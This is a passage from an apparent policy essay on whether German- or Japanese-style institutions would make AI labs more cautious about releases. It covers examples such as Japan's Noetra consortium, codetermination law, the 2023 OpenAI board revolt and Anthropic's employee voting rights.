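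The survey still suggests that individual institutions matter on their own. Companies were somewhat more likely to be lead innovators where workers changed jobs often, though this result was borderline statistically significant. The link with adult education and training was stronger. A country could therefore produce inventive companies without copying the whole American system, by combining an open labour market with the extensive training that coordinated economies are known for.

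The patent results depend heavily on the United States, and the same may be true of AI. Liberal institutions are not enough to produce a frontier lab, since Australia, Canada and Ireland have none and Britain has only DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. They aren't strictly necessary either. China is not a liberal market economy, yet Asia Times describes Noetra as a challenger to American and Chinese dominance. A very large home market, large pools of capital and many AI researchers may matter more than the type of economy.

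### Do gentler economies rely on a harsher leader?

*Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2017) offers a different explanation. In the paper's model, nobody else can observe how hard entrepreneurs try, so they make a great effort only if success pays much better than failure. A country can choose a "cutthroat" reward structure, with a wide gap between winners and losers, or a "cuddly" one, which insures entrepreneurs against failure but gets less innovation from them.

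Countries also learn from the most advanced technology in the world, and those further behind have more left to learn. The growth of a follower's technology is

**own rate of innovation ÷ (follower's technology as a share of the leader's)^φ**

where φ, the Greek letter phi, measures how much being behind helps. Suppose that gentler rewards cut a country's own rate of innovation to 80% of the leader's. At first the country falls behind, but as it does so it has more to copy and its growth speeds up. If φ is 1, the gap stops widening when its technology is at 80% of the leader's level, because 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1 and both now grow at the same rate. If φ is 0.5, the gap settles at 64%.

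In a fast-moving field, these gaps amount to short delays. If the leader's technology doubled every year, a country at 80% of its level would be about four months behind, and a country at 64% about eight months. Either country would stay that far behind permanently, but its people might still be better off than the leader's because they bear less risk.

The leader has nobody ahead to copy. If it switched to gentler rewards, its technology in the example would double every 15 months instead of every 12, and everyone else's progress would eventually slow too. Acemoglu and colleagues show that under some conditions the leader will therefore stay cutthroat while the others become cuddly. One condition is that the most advanced countries contribute much more than the rest to the world's technology.

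Applied to AI, the model suggests that German or Japanese institutions could make a developer gentler without slowing the frontier. The frontier would slow only if the leading country adopted them. Acemoglu and colleagues treat slower progress as a loss because their model leaves out accidents, but someone who thinks labs need more time for safety work might welcome it.

Even then the effect might not last. In another version of the model, two countries start with similar technology, but unions or a social democratic party rule out large rewards in one of them, so the other takes the cutthroat role. If American labs accepted tighter limits and Chinese labs were close enough behind, the frontier might move to China.

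In *Will everyone be worse off if the United States turns social democratic?* (2012), Kenworthy questions how well the model fits real countries. He was criticising an earlier version of it, *Can't We All Be More Like Scandinavians?* (2012). He points out that the gap in income per person between Sweden and the United States is more than a century old, but the two countries had similar inequality and public spending until about 1960. American companies also invented a great deal in the 1960s and 1970s, when the richest 1% received an unusually small share of income. In 2012 the World Economic Forum ranked Sweden first in the world for innovation, Finland second and the United States sixth.

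The point about timing is strong, but the rankings are weaker evidence, since a small country can be very inventive for its size and still do little to advance the world's technological frontier. Kenworthy also measures rewards by the income share of the top 1%, while Acemoglu and colleagues mean the gap between entrepreneurs who succeed and those who fail. Sweden may be more cutthroat by that definition than it looks, because, as Kenworthy notes, little prevents a successful Swedish entrepreneur from becoming very rich.

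The model deals with what innovators can earn and doesn't include supervisory boards, works councils or main banks. Nothing in it would keep a German lab with employee directors from reaching the frontier if the lab's founders could still become billionaires.

Acemoglu and colleagues present mixed evidence from the drug industry. Drug prices are higher in the United States, which had no general price controls in 2006, and American companies spent 21.8% of their sales on research that year, compared with 10.4% for German companies and 8.7% for French ones. But British companies spent 23.1%, although Britain also controlled prices, and the American figure was as low as 8% in some years. European drug companies can also sell in the United States at American prices. An AI developer can do the same, so low prices at home needn't hold it back.

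### Japan's Noetra

Noetra has more of the features of a coordinated economy than any American lab. Its core members are Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda. According to Noetra, the other participants include Japan's three largest banks (MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho), the insurers Nippon Life, Sumitomo Life and Mitsui Sumitomo, and manufacturers such as Hitachi, Toshiba, Nippon Steel and the robot maker Fanuc.

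This group is wider than a keiretsu because it includes three competing banks and other direct rivals, such as NEC and Fujitsu, or the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa. State funding probably did much to bring them together.

The engineers come mainly from the core members, the national research institute AIST, and other participants such as Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company. They are on loan, so many of them presumably have a permanent employer to return to. Those engineers have less to lose than an American researcher with stock if Noetra postpones a model, and probably less to gain if it becomes enormously valuable. But their permanent employer may be a Noetra shareholder that wants the model quickly.

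The chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, also comes from SoftBank. Stan (2026) reports in *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan* that he left SoftBank to take the job, while Asia Times describes him as a senior SoftBank executive.

The state provides a large part of the money. Jiji Press' *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture* puts the public programme at 1 trillion yen (roughly $6 billion) over five years. The industry ministry has granted the project 387.3 billion yen so far, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026). The project also has a more exploratory branch led by AIST, according to the page of the Japanese government's AI programme GENIAC (2026), so Noetra may not get the whole trillion.

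The support also depends on progress. TheCUBE Research reports that only the first two years of funding are fixed and that the rest must pass a review each year. Public money can therefore create its own deadlines. Suppose 600 billion yen is still to come, and missing a milestone to finish safety tests would raise Noetra's chance of losing it by five percentage points. The delay would have an expected cost of 30 billion yen, or about $180 million, even if no competitor gained anything.

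These sums are small by the standards of the leading labs. Okasaka's *Robot AI company Noetra is 'last chance' for Japan, CEO says* puts the state's first-year contribution at more than 380 billion yen ($2.33 billion). Anthropic's spending commitments for the twelve months after its prospectus were about thirty times as large. Noetra's shareholders also add money, but they would have to add a great deal to close that gap.

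Noetra's timetable doesn't suggest a sprint to the frontier either:

| Date | Plan |
|---|---|
| Year to March 2027 | First models for language and reasoning |
| April 2027 | Construction of a computing centre begins |
| June 2028 | The centre opens with about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips |
| Year to March 2029 | A model that handles text, images, video and audio |
| Year to March 2031 | A model that understands physical surroundings |

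Until the centre opens, Noetra will use computers that other Japanese companies operate. The Rubin chips were Nvidia's newest in July 2026, but they will be about two years old when Noetra switches them on.

Noetra's owners mostly want a model they can use. Honda expects to be the first to put it in self-driving vehicles, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and Fanuc says it invested to learn about AI that controls machines. CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) reports that Japan's government hopes to have 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by 2040.

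Owners who are also customers have some reason to be careful. If a robot injures a worker in a Honda factory, Honda bears part of the cost, and an insurer among the shareholders may bear another part. This raises the private share of harm in the delay rule. These owners also lose less money from a month's delay than a company that depends on selling access to the best model would. But self-interest gives them much more reason to prevent harm to their own factories and customers than harm to strangers, such as a cyberattack carried out with the model.

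Little is known yet about how Noetra would make these decisions. Its launch announcement includes no safety framework. Noetra plans to release its models in stages, depending on research progress and practical use. That could leave room for caution, or it could just be an ordinary product schedule.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Sakana AI

Mistral is probably the best-known European developer. Three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in 2023. France fits neither type of economy neatly, and Mistral's funding is also mixed. American venture capital firms such as Lightspeed and Andreessen Horowitz provided much of its early money. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, of which €1.3 billion came from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. ASML received about 11% of the shares and a seat on Mistral's strategic committee.

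An industrial partner with a large stake and inside knowledge is close to what Hall and Soskice describe in coordinated economies. But the deal also shows how expensive frontier AI has become. It valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, a small fraction of what Anthropic raised in its 2026 listing alone. Mistral trains its own models and releases many of them for download, but it has not overtaken the American leaders.

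Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, looked more like a typical German company. In 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding from a group that included Bosch, the software company SAP and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Much of this was research grants and future orders rather than equity. In 2024 Aleph Alpha shifted from competing to build large general-purpose models to software that helps companies and governments use AI. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said at the time that a European language model was not enough to make a business.

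Aleph Alpha's backers, including Bosch and SAP, can profit from AI by putting American models into their products, and they gain little from paying for a slightly worse German one. The model of Acemoglu and colleagues would predict roughly this, although Aleph Alpha's trouble could also be an ordinary business failure.

Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, has depended even more openly on foreign technology. *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* (Faisal, 2026) describes two Sakana products: Fugu, which combines language models from other labs into AI agents, and Namazu, which adapts models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek to Japanese needs. In late 2026 Sakana began work on its own foundation model, Sawara, for factories, government offices and defence. The company plans to release a small version in early 2027 and a larger one later.

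Sakana's shareholders include large Japanese banks and American venture capital firms such as Khosla Ventures and NEA. It also participates in Noetra. Like the German biotechnology companies, it went abroad for the kind of money that is scarce at home. A developer can get closer to the frontier this way, but each step makes it less representative of Japanese institutions. A German or Japanese lab that caught up with OpenAI might have done so with American investors, American-style pay and a founder who controls most of the votes.

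A shortage of capital alone doesn't explain Japan's difficulty. SoftBank Group, the parent company of one of Noetra's core members, has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI. Japanese investors can fund frontier AI sooner by backing an American company than by backing a new one at home.

### The selection problem

Suppose that Noetra postponed a model for a month to finish its safety tests, and that OpenAI released a more capable one without waiting. Noetra's greater distance from the frontier could alone explain the difference, so the comparison would not show that its banks, industrial shareholders and borrowed engineers were responsible.

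The delay rule shows how. In the next example, two labs have identical boards and owners, and in both 20% of any harm would fall on the people who decide about the release. The only difference is that one of them is six months behind:

| | Lab at the frontier | Lab six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm that a month's delay prevents | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Saving to the decision-makers (20%) | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
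| Value of a month's lead or position in the market | $1 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Decision | Release | Wait |

The trailing lab prevents less harm by waiting because anyone who wants to misuse its model can already use a better one. It also gives up less business, since customers who insist on the best model have gone elsewhere. With these figures, the trailing lab waits, and an outsider comparing the two labs would wrongly conclude that it had the more careful board. With other figures, the comparison could mislead in the opposite direction. A lab that needs a quick success to survive might release early, making its owners look more reckless than they are.

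Institutions may affect which labs reach the frontier as well as how those labs behave, which creates a selection problem. A comparison is fair only if the labs are equally close to the frontier. Sakana and Noetra might allow such a comparison in a few years, since they work in the same country on similar products but have different owners. Following one lab as it catches up would also help. If Noetra kept delaying models once a month's lead was worth a billion dollars, that would be much stronger evidence that its institutions cause the delays.

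Being behind the frontier also limits how much such a lab's caution can influence other labs. If a company six months behind OpenAI waits, OpenAI has no reason to do the same. A coordinated economy could even speed up the race by producing a stronger lab. A leader six months ahead can spend a month on tests and stay in front, but it would lose its lead if its rival were only three weeks behind. Noetra is less likely to speed up the race because it focuses on industry and won't compete for most of OpenAI's customers.

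Companies behind the frontier can still prevent harm by being cautious, because some harms depend more on where people use a model than on how advanced it is. A badly tested robot can crush a worker's hand even if its software is a year out of date, so Japanese workers will be safer if Noetra's owners test their robots well. Such testing wouldn't protect against dangers that first appear in the most capable models. German and Japanese companies do compete at the top of some other dangerous industries, such as chemicals, and their conduct there is better evidence of how their institutions work under pressure.

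## Would employee representatives on the board favour caution?

Employee directors could make a lab more careful because they could lose their jobs after an accident and may know of a danger that managers have not mentioned to the board. But they also gain when the company grows, and at most leading labs employees own part of it. Studies of ordinary companies find that employee directors change little. The best-known case of a lab's staff overruling its board was at OpenAI in 2023, when employees brought back the chief executive the board had fired.

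### How German employees get seats on the board

A German supervisory board appoints the company's managers and can dismiss them, and no manager may sit on it. Employees elect a third of the board if the company has more than 500 employees, and half if it has more than 2,000.

These thresholds came out of political bargains. *Codetermination and power in the workplace*, a survey from the Economic Policy Institute, traces them to the years after the Second World War, when the Allies gave employees half of the board seats at large iron, coal and steel companies. Owners in those industries had helped finance the Nazis, and the Allies wanted to spread power more widely. Unions then demanded half of the seats everywhere. They got a third in 1952 and half at the largest companies in 1976, but the business-friendly Free Democrats, then in government, insisted that shareholders keep the deciding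 vote.

Shareholders keep the final say through the chair. A candidate for chair needs two-thirds of the board's votes, and if nobody reaches that, the shareholders' representatives choose the chair alone. When the board ties twice on the same question, the chair gets a second vote. The employee side is also less united than it sounds. On a board of twelve, two of the six employee seats go to trade union representatives, one to a senior manager and three to other employees.

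A supervisory board doesn't normally decide when a product is ready. However, each company must have a list of transactions that need the board's consent, and a lab could add the release of its most capable models. The board could then block a release, although managers could appeal to the shareholders, who can override a refusal with three-quarters of the votes cast. Employee members could propose adding releases to the list, but they would need the support of at least one shareholder representative to overcome the chair's casting vote.

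Japan has no law giving employees seats on the board. Its large companies traditionally fill their boards with people who have worked there for decades, but management picks them and they don't answer to the workforce. Any effect that elected employee directors have in Germany and the Nordic countries would therefore be absent at a Japanese lab such as Noetra.

### Which labs would the law cover?

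The table applies the German thresholds to some real developers, as if all their staff worked in Germany.

| Developer | Employees | Employees' share of board seats |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at the launch of ChatGPT, November 2022 | Under 400 | None |
| Aleph Alpha, 2024 | Under 500 | None |
| OpenAI at Altman's dismissal, November 2023 | About 770 | A third |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Over 2,000 | Half |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Over 2,000 | Half |

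The law on employee representatives would not have applied to OpenAI until after it released ChatGPT, because the company had too few employees. A few hundred people can build a model that hundreds of millions use, so headcount is a poor guide to how much harm a company could do. It would become a worse guide if labs replaced staff with AI.

The problem is different when the lab is a division of a large company. If Alphabet were German, employee representatives would fill ten of the twenty seats on its supervisory board, but most of the people electing them would work on search, advertising or cloud computing, and Google DeepMind's researchers would be a small minority.

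Only employees in Germany count towards the thresholds, and only they vote. In 2017, the European Court of Justice accepted that staff abroad could be excluded from these elections. A lab with 300 people in Munich and 4,000 in San Francisco would have no employee directors.

Companies can also avoid the rules, usually by becoming an SE, a type of company available throughout the European Union in which managers and employees negotiate over board seats. If they can't agree, the company generally keeps whatever employee share it had before the change, however many people it hires later. A lab that converted when it had 450 employees could therefore keep employees off its board indefinitely. German unions have criticised Tesla for using an SE for its car factory near Berlin. Using a foreign legal form can have the same effect, because the German statutes cover only certain types of German company.

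Codetermination law exempts companies that mainly serve scientific purposes. A developer that sells subscriptions would probably not qualify for the exemption, but a non-profit research lab like the early OpenAI might. Codetermination would apply most reliably to a lab that grew slowly in one country and did not want to avoid it, and few frontier labs fit that description.

### What employee directors change at ordinary companies

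Companies with employee directors tend to be larger, older and more unionised than companies without them, so we can learn little about the directors' effect from a simple comparison. Three groups of economists have tried to isolate that effect.

In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining studied the effects of a German reform of August 1994. Until then, nearly every stock corporation, however small, had to give employees a third of the seats on its supervisory board. The reform dropped this requirement for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. The economists compared corporations registered shortly before the reform with those registered shortly after. To account for other changes at the time, they also looked at limited liability companies of the same ages, whose rules had stayed the same.

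The companies with employee directors built up more capital, such as machines and buildings, both in total and per worker. Critics of codetermination had predicted that owners would invest less because employees would use their power to take the returns. The companies also outsourced less. Wages were no higher for comparable workers, and the study found no clear effect on profits.

In 1991, Finland gave employees at companies with at least 150 staff a right to representation. In *Voice at Work* (2021), Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared companies above and below that size, before and after the law. Productivity, capital per worker and the companies' chance of survival rose slightly, while employees were no less likely to quit. The Finnish right is weaker than the German one because a company can offer seats on an advisory body instead of its board.

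Norwegian employees can claim one board seat at companies with more than 30 staff and a third of the seats (at least two) at those with more than 50. *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad, Nilsson and colleagues, 2020) found that workers at companies with employee directors earned more and had steadier incomes, but that this advantage largely disappeared in comparisons between companies of similar size and union membership.

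Interviews and surveys help explain why the effects are small. According to *Codetermination and power in the workplace*, board-level representation mostly helps the two sides share information. Shareholders' representatives learn how the company runs day to day, and employees learn about its finances and plans. Employee representatives are usually outnumbered, and they often defer to the shareholders' side because workers gain when the company does well. Their influence seems to grow in a downturn, when they sometimes help negotiate cuts in pay or hours that prevent layoffs.

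The German result on capital is the most interesting one for an AI lab, and it doesn't obviously favour caution. Employees may back investment because it makes their jobs safer. At a lab, more investment would mostly mean more data centres and chips, which would help it train more capable models sooner.

Research on social responsibility is more encouraging, though weaker. In *Board-level codetermination: A driving force for corporate social responsibility in German companies?* (2019), Scholz and Vitols scored listed German companies on how strong employee representation was. Higher-scoring companies were more likely to set targets for cutting emissions and to publish reports on social responsibility, but no more likely to join the UN Global Compact, which requires little of a company. This makes it less likely that the companies with strong representation were just better at public relations.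 But the findings are only correlations, and an industry such as car manufacturing may have both powerful unions and close scrutiny of its emissions.

Chyz and colleagues (2023) link employee representatives on the audit committees of German companies to less aggressive tax planning and financial reporting. A plausible reason is that shareholders keep the money an aggressive tax scheme saves, while employees on fixed wages get little of it but could suffer if the scheme led to a scandal. The same logic could apply to a risky AI release, provided the employees are on fixed wages.

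### Why a rare decision could be different

None of these studies measured accidents, and they could hardly have done so. In the earlier example, a month's delay cut the probability of an accident from 2% to 1.5%. If employee directors always obtained such a delay, a researcher applying the usual statistical standards would need about 10,800 releases from labs with employee directors, and as many from labs without them, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No study could realistically find an effect that small, yet each delay would save society $2.5 billion in expected harm.

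Averages also don't show the occasions when a few votes matter. On a twelve-member board with six employee representatives, the shareholders' side wins as long as it stays together. But if one shareholder representative is worried about a model, the employee representatives can vote with that person and win seven to five. Without employee directors, the same person would lose five to one. Employee votes matter most when owners disagree, as they can at Volkswagen, where a state government holds a large stake.

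Employee representatives could influence the board through what they know, even if they lost every vote. In the earlier example, where the board underestimated what a month's delay would achieve, one engineer on the board could have corrected the mistake. But an elected representative might work in sales and know nothing about the tests. Engineers could also tell the board about the risk without having seats on it, if the directors invited them.

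These arguments show that employee directors might help in a rare case, but if those directors wanted a quick release, they could equally supply the missing votes for it. Their effect therefore depends largely on what the staff of AI labs want.

### The revolt at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave the staff few details. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned the same day. Investors and senior staff spent the weekend trying to get Altman back, but the directors chose an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to join them.

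On the Monday, OpenAI's employees threatened in an open letter to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days after losing his job, following pressure from employees and investors.

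Employees had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for investors led by Thrive Capital to buy staff holdings at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

We can't tell how much the money mattered. Many employees admired Altman, and the directors had not given them a good reason to accept his removal. They might also have feared that OpenAI would collapse and their work would be lost. Microsoft promised to match their pay, so leaving would have been less of a sacrifice than it looked. And since the dispute was apparently about trust, the staff were not deciding whether to delay an unsafe model. The revolt does show that employees can defeat a lab's board within days without holding any seats on it.

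Their power came from the American labour market. California doesn't enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor, and most American employees can resign at once. German professionals often have to give several months' notice, and an employer can bar them from working for competitors for up to two years if it pays them at least half of what they earned before. A German lab's staff would have a formal voice on the board but would find it harder to threaten to leave, so codetermination might not make them more powerful overall.

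OpenAI was large enough in 2023 that German rules would have given employees a third of the board seats. On a six-member board, the other four members could still have dismissed Altman over the objections of the two employee representatives. But the representatives could have warned them how the staff would react, and the four might then have prepared a better explanation or decided against dismissal. In either case, employee directors would probably have strengthened Altman's position.

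Staff views also change as people join and leave. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that leading researchers who worried more about safety have since left OpenAI. One was Jan Leike, who helped lead its work on controlling highly capable AI and complained publicly in May 2024 that safety had taken second place to products. If cautious people leave after losing an argument, an employee election held a year later will produce less cautious representatives.

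### What shares do to an employee's interests

If a lab delayed a model by a month and the news cut its share price by 2%, an employee with $5 million in shares would lose $100,000, while one paid only in wages would lose nothing directly.

They would also gain different amounts from the lower risk. As before, the delay cuts the probability of an accident from 2% to 1.5%. Assume an accident would make the shares worthless and put everyone out of work, and that losing the job would cost each person $200,000 before they found an equally good one.

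| Employee's shares | Cost of the delay | Expected loss avoided | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $100,000 | $26,000 | Release |
| $50,000 | $1,000 | $1,250 | Wait |
| None | $0 | $1,000 | Wait |

With these figures, employees prefer to wait if they own less than about $67,000 in shares. Above that, they have the same interest as any other shareholder, and the more shares they own, the larger the financial loss their concern for other people has to outweigh. The employee with $5 million in shares would give up $74,000 by waiting, even though waiting would be better for society.

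The size of the price fall matters as much as the size of the holding. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion soon after its listing, based on Lichtenberg's figures for its shares and the closing price of $88.91 that Zinner reports for 20 November. A 2% fall would wipe out $30 billion. If a month's lead were worth only $1 billion, as in the earlier example, the price should fall by less than 0.1%, and the employee with $5 million in shares would lose about $3,300. That is well below the $26,000 gained through lower risk, so even a wealthy employee would have a selfish reason to wait. Shares make employees impatient mainly when investors see a delay as a sign of deeper trouble, or when the delay threatens a sale like the one in 2023.

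The founders have much more at stake. At that price, each founder's ordinary shares were worth around $21 billion, so a 2% fall would cost each more than $400 million on paper. According to Lichtenberg, they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces what they would lose personally, but they may also care how much their donations can achieve.

A stock market listing has mixed effects on the rest of the staff. It makes it easier for employees to sell their stakes, as Fortune (2026) noted when Anthropic first filed for a listing. Someone who has sold most of their shares can support a delay without losing much money. Those who haven't sold will see every day how investors value the company's plans.

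Someone paid only in wages won't always favour caution either. If the delay let a competitor win a large contract and raised the chance of layoffs by half a percentage point, the wage earner would no longer gain from waiting. That may be one reason employee directors at ordinary companies so often agree with shareholders.

Pay may therefore matter more than board seats. German unions expect their members on supervisory boards to hand over most of their directors' fees, largely to a foundation that supports research and students. This helps keep them independent of the companies they oversee. A union official on a lab's board would probably own none of its shares and could support a costly delay without losing money, although the official might know less about AI than the researchers. If a German lab paid its researchers the way OpenAI does, the employees they elected to the board would have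 much the same financial interests as employees of American labs.

### What else lab employees have asked for

Some lab employees have taken risks to make their companies more open. In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, several of them anonymously. They asked AI companies to allow staff to criticise their employer, to create a way to report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and outside experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

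The letter followed the news that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had refused to sign even though he expected to lose about $1.7 million. OpenAI later dropped the threat. People who would act against such a large financial stake may be rare.

Only 13 people signed the 2024 letter, compared with the 700 who signed the 2023 letter supporting Altman. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2024 signatories were criticising an employer in public, while the later signatories of the 2023 letter were agreeing with nearly all of their colleagues. A secret ballot for board seats might reveal more concern about safety than open letters do, or it might show that most employees are content with the pace of development.

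More people have protested over military work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their companies to hold to the same limits. That April more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work, but Google went ahead with an agreement.

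Military work has also driven the effort to unionise Google DeepMind. Around 300 of its London staff were trying to join the Communication Workers Union in April 2025, after Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons. In May 2026 union members there voted to seek formal recognition, with the union Unite as a partner. A British union with enough support can obtain recognition through a public body if the employer refuses, but it then has a right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. It would need a voluntary agreement or the threat of a strike to gain any say over military contracts or model releases.

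Judging by these campaigns, a lab's employee directors would probably resist some customers and some uses of AI, and they might support more openness inside the company. In the letters on military work, employees did not ask for later releases or a bigger safety budget. An employee who refuses to help build weapons may still want the next model released as soon as possible.

The record also suggests that employees succeed when management needs them and they are nearly unanimous, as at OpenAI in 2023. A company as large as Google can more easily ignore a few hundred signatures. Board seats would help most when only a minority of the staff objects, because that minority could keep raising the matter in the boardroom after the news coverage ended.

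### Anthropic's vote for employees

Anthropic has given its staff a formal role in choosing one director. Its prospectus describes a class of stock, Class E, for employees other than the founders. These shares give holders no claim on profits and a vote only on "certain limited matters".

The most important of these concerns the "designated" director, one of the four directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects. According to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of TechCrunch reporting, the board's nominating committee can object when the trust picks this director or removes them without alleging misconduct. The committee can then put the decision to a vote of the employees, who can block it by siding with the committee.

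That seat could decide who controls the board, because without it the trust and the founders normally choose three directors each. If the committee and the employees reject the trust's candidate for the last seat, the trust has no majority until it finds someone they will accept. This may be why Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and the employees can together overrule the trust. Popular AI describes the employees' other votes only as covering "specified protections", which suggests that those votes concern the company's structure more than its products.

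If the trust wanted to appoint a director who favoured a long delay before the next release, and the nominating committee objected, the employees would have to choose between a body with no financial interest in the company and a committee of its board. Many of them would own shares that a delay might make less valuable, but they could still approve the cautious candidate. The outcome would depend heavily on what the staff believed at the time. According to 凤凰网's summary, TechCrunch compared this to the power that employees had over OpenAI's board in 2023, except that it is now written into the company's rules.

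Employees may also have some influence as ordinary shareholders. According to the same account, the trust continues unless 85% of the ordinary shareholders' votes go against it or it steps down with the board's approval. If employees and founders together held more than 15% of those votes, they could stop investors from abolishing the trust.

This is a long way from German codetermination:

| | German company with over 2,000 employees | Anthropic |
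|---|---|---|
| Directors that employees choose | Half of the supervisory board | None |
| When employees vote | Regularly, about every five years | When the nominating committee objects to the trust's decision |
| Who names the candidates | Employees and unions | The trust |
| Basis | National law | The company's own rules |

German employees put their own representatives on the board, while Anthropic's employees can only settle a dispute between the trust and the nominating committee over the designated director. They cannot start a vote themselves. If the trust and the committee agreed on someone all the employees thought reckless, the employees would have no say.

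The German arrangement would also give staff better information. Employee representatives on a supervisory board receive its papers and can question managers at every meeting, so they could ask about test results months before a release. Anthropic's employees would vote on a director knowing only what they had learned in their jobs or what the two sides chose to tell them.

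## Could works councils or safety representatives delay a release?

A German works council could hold up overtime before a launch, or software that records what researchers do, but it has no right to block the release of a model. In Norway, another coordinated economy, an elected safety representative can stop dangerous work at once without management's agreement. That right covers only danger to workers, and most of the people a dangerous model could harm don't work for the lab.

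### The rights of a German works council

Germany's *Works Constitution Act* (2001) lets employees elect a works council at any workplace with at least five permanent staff. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it would have been too small for employee directors under German law, but its staff could have elected a works council of up to nine members.

The employer must give the council the information it needs for its duties "in good time". In companies with more than 100 permanent employees, the council also appoints a finance committee, which meets monthly and hears about production and investment plans. At a lab, these could include the safety budget and the dates of upcoming releases, unless sharing them would reveal trade secrets. The fine for failing to inform the committee is at most €10,000, which is trivial for a company that values a month's lead at $1 billion.

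The employer must also consult the council about new working procedures, including the use of AI, early enough for the council's objections to affect the plans. The employer doesn't have to accept those objections. If the council has to assess an AI system that the company wants to introduce, section 80 treats an outside expert as necessary. The employer must pay for the expert, according to the law firm Covington's guide *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026).

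Section 87 goes further and requires the council's consent on listed matters, including working hours, temporary overtime, health protection and "technical devices designed to monitor" employees. German courts read the last category broadly. According to Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, a system needs consent if it is objectively suitable for monitoring, even if the employer does not intend to monitor anyone. The alliance estimates that 80% of IT applications can reveal something about their users' performance or behaviour.

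### What happens when they disagree

On matters that require consent, the employer can act only if the council agrees, according to Berlin's Business Location Center. If they disagree, the dispute goes to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides agree on an independent chair. The chair abstains from the first vote but breaks a tie in the second. The committee must consider the interests of both the company and its employees, so it will often allow a plan with conditions.

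The Act requires the committee to work "without delay" but sets no deadline. If the two sides can't agree on a chair, a labour court appoints one, which can take up to four weeks before any appeal. A bitter dispute could therefore last for months. A lab that expected frequent disputes could set up a standing committee.

The council cannot call a strike or stop work by itself. Its power comes entirely from the employer's need for its consent, so the table shows which of a lab's decisions the council could affect.

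| Decision | Council's right | Could it cause a delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Overtime before a launch | Consent | Yes |
| Recording who opens or copies a model's files | Consent | Yes |
| Staff use of a new model | Consultation, and consent if the system records their work | Probably |
| Replacing researchers with AI | Consultation, and often compensation for staff | Only briefly |
| Safety budget | Information | No |
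| Public release of a model | At most information | No |

Suppose a launch needs another 480 hours of work from each engineer. They would finish in eight weeks at 60 hours a week and in twelve weeks at 40, so a council that refused overtime could delay the launch by a month. In the earlier example, a month's delay lowered the risk because the lab used it for safety work, but here the engineers would only spread the same work over more time. The council could offer to accept overtime in return for more testing, but if management refused, the conciliation committee would rule only on the working hours.

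A works council's right to consent to monitoring could make a lab less safe. A developer that wants to stop employees from stealing a model may need detailed records of who opens its files, and the council could delay the system that creates them. The law firm Noerr says Germany's Federal Labour Court regards the consent right as a right of defence, so it helps employees resist surveillance but not demand better security. Another law firm, Luther, complains that some councils obstruct new software simply to exercise their rights.

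Councils would have more influence over the lab's own use of a model. A coding assistant that stores researchers' requests probably needs the council's consent, and if the lab relies on it to build the next model, a dispute could slow development. But the dispute would be about privacy or workload, and a good privacy agreement would end it even if the model were dangerous in other ways.

These rights exist to protect the company's own workforce. The Act also gives councils the task of promoting environmental protection, but defines this as covering the company's own buildings, equipment and working methods. A council has no say over the risk that a stranger could use the model for a cyberattack. It may not even represent the people who understand that risk best, because the Act excludes executive staff. These include experts who do work important to the company's development and largely make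 their own decisions, and a lab's head of safety research could easily be one of them.

A lab could promise more in a voluntary agreement, for example to show the council its test results before every release. Unless the agreement said otherwise, management could end it with three months' notice.

### Norway's right to stop work

In Norway, a single elected safety representative can halt dangerous work, a power no German works council has. The Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority's *Section 6-3. The safety representative's right to halt dangerous work* allows this if the representative considers that employees' life or health is in immediate danger and nothing else can avert it. The work stays halted until the authority decides whether it may continue. The representative must tell the employer at once, may stop only as much work as necessary, and is not liable for the company's losses.

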